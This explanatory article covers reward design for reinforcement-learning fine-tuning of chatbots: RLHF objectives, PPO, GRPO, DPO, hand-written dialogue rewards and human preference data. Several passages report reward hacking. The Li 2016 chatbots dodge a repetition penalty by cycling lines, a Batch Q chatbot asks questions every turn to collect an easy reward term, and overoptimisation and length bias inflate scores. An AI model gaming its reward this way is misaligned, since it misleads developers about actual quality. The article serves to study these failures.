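# Rewards for chatbot response quality in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and how algorithms are compared on them

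## What does the reward do when a chatbot is fine-tuned?

A chatbot is a large language model that developers have trained to answer people. The model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is after any given text, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions and instructions. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make answers with high rewards more probable.

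Reinforcement learning came to language models from game-playing and control. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also known as the RLHF Book) traces the move from a 2017 experiment, in which agents learned Atari games from people's choices between samples of play, to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. ChatGPT used the same recipe with small changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward derives from people's judgements. By 2026 the leading chatbots go through many rounds of training, and a growing share of their reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Most requests to a chatbot can't be checked this way, so someone has to decide how to set the reward.

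### One training step

Let x be the prompt a user sends and y the chatbot's complete response. The policy π is the chatbot in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The probability that it answers x with y is π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, normally the output of supervised fine-tuning. The reward r(x,y) is a single number assigned to the prompt and response together.

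Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A good response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. A poor one tells the student to say they had no time and leave the professor to deal with it. In a training step, the software draws this prompt from its collection and the policy writes several responses, for example four, which differ because sampling is random. The reward function gives each finished response a number. The algorithm compares that number with a standard for what to expect on this prompt, and the difference is the response's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the response more probable. If it is negative, the algorithm moves them in the opposite direction.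 The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment. The slightly changed policy then responds to the next prompt, and over thousands of steps these small changes add up to a chatbot with different habits.

All the tokens of a response share one reward, so if a long reply opens well and ends badly, the reward does not show where it went wrong. Algorithms usually credit the whole reward to the last token. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that this looks odd, since a reader grasps the core of an answer well before its final word. The paper also proves that if the reward of a response is the sum of some unknown rewards for its tokens, then updates computed from the sum alone are right on average. Individual updates can still be very noisy, and algorithms differ largely in how they reduce the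 noise.

### The objective and its optimum

An algorithm that pursued reward and nothing else would end by putting all the probability on whichever response scores highest. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x,y)] is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for diverging. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has β · ln 10, or about 2.3β, subtracted from its reward.

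*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good people would find a response. Its predictions are accurate only for text similar to its training data, so the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. The penalty also keeps responses varied, because a policy trained only to maximize reward might collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

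The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The new probability of each response is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β), then divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the student's question had only two possible responses, a curt one with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a polite one with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. At β = 0.5 the two products are 0.8 · e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48, so the polite response has a probability of about 0.65. At β = 0.1 its product is 0.2 · e¹⁰ ≈ 4,405, and its probability is almost 1. The mixture at β = 0.5 gives an objective of about 0.41, which is higher than either keeping the reference model or always giving the polite response. Keeping the reference model gives 0.2, because the polite response appears a fifth of the time and the penalty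 is zero. Always giving the polite response gives about 0.195, which is the reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 · ln 5.

Under this formula, only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, because the addition cancels in the division. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reported β of 0.1 means little without knowing the scale of the reward. The starting model also strongly affects the result, because the reward rescales the probabilities that model already assigns. A response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14β higher than the other responses before it is as likely as all of them together.

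Nobody can compute this optimum for a real chatbot, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses of every length. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different responses of a hundred tokens. Training algorithms either approach the optimum by sampling or avoid computing Z(x).

### How the algorithms use the reward

REINFORCE (1992) is the most direct method. It samples a response and changes the weights in proportion to r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response more probable. Implementers usually include the KL penalty in the reward first; *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the common form, r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If all the rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, even the bad ones, and a higher reward only makes the push larger. Implementers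 therefore subtract a baseline, such as the batch's average reward, so that the update pushes down the probability of below-average responses. Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and the pushes from a constant therefore cancel on average.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. With four responses whose rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one gets an advantage of 2 − (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ +1.33, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.33. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps its baseline independent of it, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued for using RLOO in RLHF, on the grounds that a pre-trained language model is a stable enough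 starting point to make more complex methods unnecessary.

The first ChatGPT was trained with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO adds a value model, typically about the size of the policy, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline, so different tokens in one response can receive different advantages. It also deducts the KL penalty token by token and limits the size of each change. PPO commonly takes several update steps on one batch of responses, and for every token it tracks the ratio of the current probability to the probability when the response was generated. Once the ratio has moved outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage gets no further push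 after it passes 0.12. PPO needs a lot of memory because the policy, reference model, reward model and value model must all be available during training.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for training on mathematics, with 64 sampled responses per question. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token of the response gets that value. Take the rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0 again. Their mean is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best response more probable and the worst less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing to it. If all four had the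 same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute only the KL penalty, which GRPO places in the loss as a separate term.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same GRPO advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, while under RLOO the highest and lowest advantages would shrink to ±0.013. This can be harmful with a learned reward, because a gap of 0.01 may be nothing but error in the reward model, and GRPO trains on it as hard as on a gap of 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, and shows that its advantages equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor (4/3 in a group of four). He also sees a drawback in omitting the division, since this reduces the weight of hard questions on which only a few sampled answers succeed.

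In best-of-N, the model writes N responses, the reward function scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. In the two-response example, the user sees the polite reply if it appears at least once among the N responses, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ: 0.59 for N = 4, 0.67 for N = 5, and 0.97 for N = 16. Raising N works much like lowering β, except that only the order of the rewards matters, not their size. Each answer takes N times as much computing. Developers can do this extra computing once, during training, by using the highest-scoring responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, a procedure called rejection sampling. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek used it to help build a set of about 800,000 examples for the reasoning model R1.

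Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward at all. It learns from preference pairs: a prompt, a response y_w that somebody preferred, and a response y_l that lost. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the optimum and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for both responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, the probability that y_w beats y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards, and in the difference Z(x) disappears. The loss that remains contains only probabilities under the policy and the reference model:

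loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The algebra holds in the earlier example. At β = 0.5, the best policy gave the polite response a probability of 0.65 and the curt one 0.35, and 0.5 · [ln(0.65/0.2) − ln(0.35/0.8)] comes to 1, the reward gap that produced those probabilities.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with the largest weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is still implicit in the reference probabilities inside the loss. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when the preferred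 response becomes less probable, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls more.

REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO are online methods, which learn from responses that the policy produces during training. They therefore need a reward that can score, on demand, text that no person has judged. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from preference pairs in a dataset fixed beforehand. This makes training simpler and takes less compute, but the new responses the policy begins to write are never scored. Developers can bring DPO closer to online training by sampling new responses from the current model, collecting preferences on them and running DPO again. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a stage of preference training on about a million pairs that include the model's own responses.

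### Why quality is harder to reward than a correct answer

For a maths problem with a known answer, the reward can be 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this rule with GRPO. A program can apply the rule quickly and consistently. Code can be checked in a similar way, by compiling it or running tests on it.

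The student's email has no single correct reply. Acceptable replies would differ in warmth, length and frankness about the excuse, and sensible people would rank them differently. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write that the ground truth in such cases is a spectrum of human preferences, so scoring a reply requires a reward model, which introduces approximation errors. These errors do more harm than ordinary measurement errors because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including replies whose scores are too high. Past a certain point, the score can keep rising while quality does not, which researchers call overoptimisation.

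The use of the KL penalty reflects the same contrast. Lambert reports that it has become less common as checkable rewards have spread, and that many projects training models to reason omit it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve maths problems with tools and scores them with a rule-based verifier, also omits it. This makes sense if the penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy where a reward model is accurate, because a sound rule for checking answers stays accurate as the policy drifts. However, such a rule covers little of what a chatbot's users care about, since a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the explanation around it is clear, muddled or three times too long.

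### Reward, metric and wanted quality

When a paper reports that an algorithm improved response quality, "quality" can mean any of three things. The training reward is the number the algorithm optimizes. The evaluation metric is a number researchers compute after training to compare models. For chatbots it is often a win rate, the share of prompts on which the new model's response beats a fixed opponent's. Zeng and colleagues mention both human raters and judge models (language models that score or compare responses) as ways to decide which response wins. The wanted quality is how well the responses serve the people who read them. No instrument measures this directly, and the RLHF Book calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

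The training reward, the evaluation metric and the developers' goal differ even in mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward was a reward model's score, and the metric was accuracy on benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% before reinforcement learning to 51.7% after it. The developers wanted a model with better mathematical reasoning in general, and used the benchmarks as a proxy for it. Because the benchmarks are scored against known answers, a flaw in the reward model could not inflate the measured accuracy.

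Chat evaluations often lack that protection. If the reward model and the judge behind the win rate both score long answers higher, training can raise both numbers by lengthening the responses, which leaves the reader with more text to get through. Even without such a flaw, the reward alone is a poor basis for comparing algorithms. In the two-response example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.65 to almost 1, although the reward function is the same and the optimisation is perfect in both cases. An algorithm run with the smaller β would look better for that reason alone. A higher win rate is stronger evidence to the extent that the judge's errors differ from the reward's.

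## Can good conversation be written down as a formula?

Before reward models became common, researchers who trained chatbots by reinforcement learning often wrote the reward by hand. They listed some qualities of good conversation, chose a measure of each that a program could compute, and added up the results. Such a reward takes little compute, and anyone can read the formula to see exactly what it scores.

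The chatbots of the mid-2010s were sequence-to-sequence models, small networks that read the last turns of a conversation and wrote the next one. Developers trained them to predict the next line in large collections of dialogue, such as film subtitles. The models were known for constantly replying "I don't know", which was a safe prediction because it can follow almost any line. Two copies of a model talking to each other could also get stuck repeating "See you later".

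### A reward for keeping the conversation going

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to cure these faults with a reward in three parts. Call the new reply a, the partner's last line q, and the speaker's own line before that p. The first part measures ease of answering:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log P(s|a)

The sum runs over eight dull replies that the researchers collected by hand, among them "I have no idea". P(s|a) is the probability that an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model would answer a with the dull reply s, and Nₛ is the number of tokens in s. The reward r₁ is higher when dull replies to a are less likely. If the tokens of the dull replies typically have a probability of 0.5 after a, r₁ is about 0.69, and if they have a probability of 0.05, it is about 3.0.

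The second part, information flow, penalises speakers for repeating themselves:

r₂ = −log cos(h_p, h_a)

Here h_p and h_a are the network's vectors for the speaker's previous line and the new one. The cosine is near 1 when the two lines mean nearly the same thing. A cosine of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.05, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 1.61.

A string of random words could do well on both counts, since it repeats nothing and may not invite a stock answer. The third part, semantic coherence, is there to prevent this:

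r₃ = (1/N_a) log P(a|q,p) + (1/N_q) log P_back(q|a)

The first term is high when the reply is probable given the conversation. The second term uses a model trained in reverse, to predict the partner's line from the reply. "I don't know" scores high on the first term and low on the second, because it gives no clue to what the partner said. The full reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃, and the paper does not justify the weights.

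For training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns, starting from a subtitle line. A form of REINFORCE credited each reply with the reward of the whole dialogue, so a reply's reward also depended on the replies it led to. The researchers started from a model they had already trained on the coherence term alone, and the human evaluation compared the final chatbot with that model.

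Three raters compared each of 500 pairs of single replies. They preferred the new model's reply in 40% of cases and the opponent's in 36%, a small difference. They found the new model's reply easier to answer in 52% of cases and the opponent's in 23%. The largest gap came from 200 simulated conversations of five turns each, where the new model won 72% and lost 12%. The reward clearly had its intended effect on the model's behavior. However, both speakers in those conversations were copies of the same chatbot, so the 72% win rate is weak evidence of how a person would have found talking to it.

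The average simulated dialogue also grew from 3.40 to 4.48 turns. This is weaker evidence, because a dialogue was considered over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or repeated itself, and the reward already penalised both.

The transcripts show how the model earned its reward. It tended to end a line with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" It also avoided the r₂ penalty, which compares a speaker's line only with that speaker's previous one. In one dialogue, both speakers kept cycling through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Neither said the same thing twice in a row, so the penalty never applied. Li and colleagues wrote that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, and that the system should ideally receive rewards from people.

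### Scoring a reply against a human one

There was another kind of formula to hand. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation had long scored a program's text by counting the words it shares with a text that a person wrote. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, takes the n-grams of the program's text (runs of n consecutive words) and computes Pₙ, the share of them that also occur in the human text. BLEU-N combines these shares up to length N:

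BLEU-N = b · (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b lowers the score of texts shorter than the human one. ROUGE is a family of measures for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides this sequence's length by the length of each text and combines the two fractions.

Suppose a person advises the student with the late assignment, "Say sorry and ask for a new date." A chatbot writes, "Say sorry and ask for a new laptop." Seven of its eight words match, and so do six of its seven word pairs, so BLEU-2 is √(7/8 · 6/7) ≈ 0.87 and ROUGE-L is 7/8 ≈ 0.88. Another chatbot writes, "Apologise, explain briefly, then propose Friday." This is good advice, but it scores zero on both measures because it shares no words with the human answer.

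*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested how closely such scores match human opinion. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five replies to each. One reply was a random line from elsewhere, three came from different chatbots, and one came from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded the ratings of two who agreed too little with the rest.

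On Twitter, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.36 for BLEU-2 and 0.12 for ROUGE, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 replies. On the Ubuntu conversations, no measure had a significant correlation. Measures that use word vectors to compare the meanings of words did no better. The raters were consistent with one another. When the researchers split them into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

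Even the 0.36 correlation came partly from superficial features. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", the correlation fell to 0.20. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the human reply and 0.10 for replies whose length differed more, although people rated the two groups almost the same.

The study is small, and each conversation had only one human reply to compare with. More reference replies would give a good answer more chances to match, but no practical number would cover all the good answers that open conversation allows. A measure that needs a human answer to every prompt also can't score a conversation that takes a new turn. Li and colleagues had already decided against using BLEU to evaluate their chatbot, since they had not trained it to predict the next line. The chatbot's BLEU score was 1.28, against 1.44 for the opponent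 it beat in 72% of conversations.

### Cheerful replies that miss the point

Two years later, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Sentiment for Sequence-to-Sequence Chatbot Response with Performance Analysis*, used reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more positive. Their reward again had three parts:

R = αR₁ + βR₂ + (1 − α − β)R₃

R₁ is the average log-probability per token of the reply given the user's message, much like the first term of r₃ above. R₂ is the output of a network trained to judge whether a message and a reply belong together. R₃ is the output of a sentiment classifier, a network that scores how positive a sentence is from 0 to 1. The classifier was right on 87% of the tweets held back for testing. The formula now combined the outputs of learned models, although people still chose which outputs to include and how to weight them.

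Thirty graduate students rated the replies, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning raised the sentiment rating from 0.161 to 0.698, while the rating for coherence (whether the reply was a good answer to the message) fell from 0.548 to 0.346 and the rating for grammar fell from 0.999 to 0.925.

The automatic scores barely reflected this loss. The researchers retrained the three networks behind the reward and used them as evaluation metrics. The metric for R₁ fell slightly, from −0.755 to −0.839. The metric for R₂ rose from 0.762 to 0.792, although the students found the replies much less coherent. A retrained copy has the same design and training data as the original, so it can easily make the same mistakes.

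Lee and colleagues reported that their metrics were "well correlated" with human evaluation, with coefficients of 0.728 for coherence, 0.885 for sentiment and 0.543 for grammar. Each coefficient was calculated from only six points, the average scores of the untuned chatbot and five modified ones. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the sentiment coefficient does. The coherence coefficient is for the R₁ metric only. The paper gives no coefficient for R₂, but it works out to about 0.39 from the published averages.

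An extended study, *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot* (2020), shows that a quality can decline when the formula leaves it out. On a Chinese corpus, the R₂ metric was 0.664 before reinforcement learning. When R₂ had zero weight, the metric dropped to about 0.59, regardless of how the weight was divided between R₁ and R₃. With a weight of 0.3, it was 0.641, and the sentiment score was still far above the untuned chatbot's. Reinforcement learning had the best coherence ratings of the four methods on two of the three corpora, but it beat the untuned chatbot on only one of the three.

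*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a chatbot for choosing the reply a person had actually made in a recorded conversation, and penalized it for choosing a random reply from elsewhere. This requires no labels and no theory of what makes conversation good. But a random reply is usually off topic, so the reward mostly teaches a chatbot to stay on topic, and it doesn't indicate which of two relevant replies is better.

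### Seven signals from real conversations

All these rewards describe the chatbot's own text. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, kept the hand-written formula but took most of its inputs from how people responded, an idea that companies with far more users later took up. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a website, let people talk to them, and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven terms:

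| Term | What the program computed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 for a question word in the chatbot's reply, plus 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's answer | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the user's answer is, according to a model that predicts emojis | 0.142 |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
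| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning of the reply to the user's message | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with the credit shrinking for replies further from the end | 0.120 |

Most of the terms have some support in research on human conversation, where laughter is associated with solidarity and questions are part of active listening. The programs are much cruder than the research, and the laughter rule, taken literally, would also count "what" and "that". The question term is the only one the chatbot can collect without the user's help, and Jaques and colleagues warned that it was easy to exploit.

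Training was offline, using only the 14,232 pairs. The researchers compared six versions of Q-learning, a method in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible next token, and the chatbot picks the token with the highest estimate. This is risky with a fixed dataset, because the estimates for tokens that are rare in the data are little more than noise, and picking the highest estimate favours those that are too high by accident. In online training, the policy would try such a token, earn little and correct the estimate, but in offline training the error stays.

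Batch Q is the plain version. Batch Q + MC estimates each future reward several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and keeps the lowest estimate. DBCQ draws candidate tokens from the reference model and picks the one with the highest estimate. The other three methods add a KL penalty, set to the equivalent of β = 2 in the usual objective. KL-control Q is the basic form. KL-control Ψ replaces the maximum over estimates with a smoother average that is less sensitive to a single error, and KL-control MA Ψ also builds its reference model by averaging several chatbots.

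Ninety paid workers then talked to the chatbots and gave 718 ratings, on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Training without a KL penalty badly degraded the chatbots' language. The Batch Q chatbot asked a question every turn and always wrote up to the limit of 30 tokens, with lines like "where did you say to me?" This satisfied the one term of the reward that didn't depend on the user's response. The chatbots trained with a KL penalty kept to plausible English, became more polite and cheerful, and received significantly higher ratings.

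In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), the group repeated the experiment with more data and a revised reward. Its appendix also adds the untuned model's ratings to the 2019 results. In the table, total ratings are sums over the five scales, so they range from 5 to 35. Votes are users' clicks for and against single replies, and user reward combines the signals taken from people's answers. Both are relative to an average of zero.

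| Method | Total rating, 2019 | Votes, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | User reward, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 18.59 | +0.19 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | −0.16 | 8.70 | +0.01 |
| Batch Q + MC | 11.07 | −0.07 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | −0.23 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | +0.02 | 12.18 | +0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | +0.13 | 11.30 | +0.25 |
| KL-control MA Ψ | 14.44 | +0.13 | – | – |

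In 2019, the untuned model scored about four points higher than the best trained chatbot, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. People responded more positively to the chatbots with a KL penalty, which the reward was designed to encourage, but rated them lower.

More reward did not mean better ratings among the trained chatbots either. In 2019, KL-control Q received the most reward in a comparison of the ten best conversations but had the lowest total rating of the three methods with a KL penalty. That finding is fragile, since KL-control Ψ received more reward over all conversations. The follow-up found the reverse, with the most user reward for KL-control Ψ and the better rating for KL-control Q. Both differences in rating are within the margin of error, while the gap to the untuned model is more solid.

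### Choosing the terms by their results

For the follow-up, Jaques and colleagues used user votes as well as psychology to choose the terms. They computed 30 candidate rewards for replies that users had voted on and kept those that were higher for the replies users liked. This ruled out conversation length and left eight terms. The largest weights, 0.15 each, went to two measures of similarity to the user's message and two penalties for repetition, one within a reply and one across the conversation. User sentiment, user laughter, the chatbot's own sentiment and questions had weights of 0.10 each. The dataset had grown to 45,179 pairs after filtering, and 80 workers gave 600 ratings.

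The trained chatbots still scored lower than the untuned model, with the widest gap on diversity, where KL-control Q scored 2.65 and the untuned model 4.05. They also repeated themselves more, although 30% of the reward's weight went to avoiding repetition. The researchers suspected that the dataset was too small and that training had limited the chatbots to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in that data. If so, the formula was only part of the problem, and the same reward might have produced better results with more data or with online training. The researchers also conceded that the reward's terms were unlikely to cover everything that makes a good conversation.

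Both studies also trained chatbots on one reward term at a time. In 2019, the chatbot trained on user sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.40, slightly above the 14.67 for the seven-part reward with the same algorithm. Semantic similarity came last with 12.43. In 2020, the repetition penalty came first with 15.48, well above the 11.30 for the full eight-part reward and close to the untuned model's 16.03. Adding plausible terms to the formula therefore did not improve it. The chatbot trained on users' votes ranked in the middle in 2020 and near the bottom in 2019, probably because people seldom voted.

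### Which terms are still in use

By 2025, developers mostly took their main reward from reward models, language-model judges or checks of correct answers. They still added hand-written terms, usually to suppress a fault that a program can detect reliably. DeepSeek trained R1 with a format reward for placing its reasoning between prescribed markers. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deducts reward from responses that approach the maximum length, and the deduction grows with each extra token.

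Repetition penalties are also still used, for much the same reason as in 2016. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a reward that penalised wrong answers less if the reasoning before them was longer. This was meant to encourage the model to keep thinking about hard problems. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning by repeating itself, so the researchers added a penalty for repeated n-grams.

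## How are human ratings turned into a reward?

People can often tell which of two responses is better without being able to write down a rule for it. Developers therefore pay people to compare responses, then train a reward model to predict their choices.

### Who rates, and by what instructions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates ranked responses as the researchers did (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A contractor read a prompt, usually written by a customer, and ranked four to nine responses to it. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The reward and the final evaluation used different definitions of a good response. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness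 above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking responses for the reward, but reversed the order for the evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about".

Anthropic largely let its raters define what made a response good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. The researchers chose workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for the lighter checking. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

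For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. The prompts come from logs of real conversations with chatbots, and the responses come from 17 models. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency in the language for responses in languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each rater marked both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then chose one of six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Raters were to base their preference on helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They were to consider length only when everything else was equal, and then lean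 towards the shorter response.

Raters could use a search engine but not a language model. They skipped every request for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has no direct examples of some of the questions where a bad answer harms the user most.

HelpSteer3 is unusual because it is public. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Most teams buy comparisons from specialist vendors. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Developers prefer raters to compare responses from the model being trained, because each model has its own writing habits. For Llama 2, Meta collected data in 14 stages. Anyone who trains on HelpSteer3 instead uses comparisons of responses from models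 that were popular in August 2024.

### Scores or choices

Raters could also score each response separately, but they use scales differently. For example, a strict rater might give two responses 2 and 3, while a generous rater gives them 4 and 5, even though both think the second is better. Asking raters which response is better removes this difference. Lambert reports that it is common practice to train on relative rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

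A choice carries less information than a score. The preferred response may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers, and the label doesn't show this. Scores can show it, and scores on separate qualities can also suggest why one response was preferred. Developers can turn scores into choices by pairing a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, but they can't recover scores from choices. There is also some evidence that raters score more consistently when they see several responses together. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) based its study design on an earlier finding that raters agreed most when they saw several outputs for one input and gave each an absolute rating.

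HelpSteer3 collects both helpfulness scores and comparisons between responses, and links them. For example, "much better" requires a gap of at least two points in helpfulness. Raters' habits still affect the comparisons as well as the scores. In the three parts of the dataset that one vendor handled, raters typically judged one response "better", while in the part that another vendor handled, results clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

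### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to a reward, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. Suppose every response has a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). A response twice as strong as its rival then wins two times out of three. Writing each strength as eʳ lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A gives

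P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the derivation of DPO also uses. The first response's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first.

The network that produces the scores is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number for the whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train chatbots of up to 175 billion. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum to which each comparison contributes

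loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores two replies to the student's question 1.5 and 0.5, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the rater does prefer the first, and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. An update raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so badly predicted choices count most, as in DPO.

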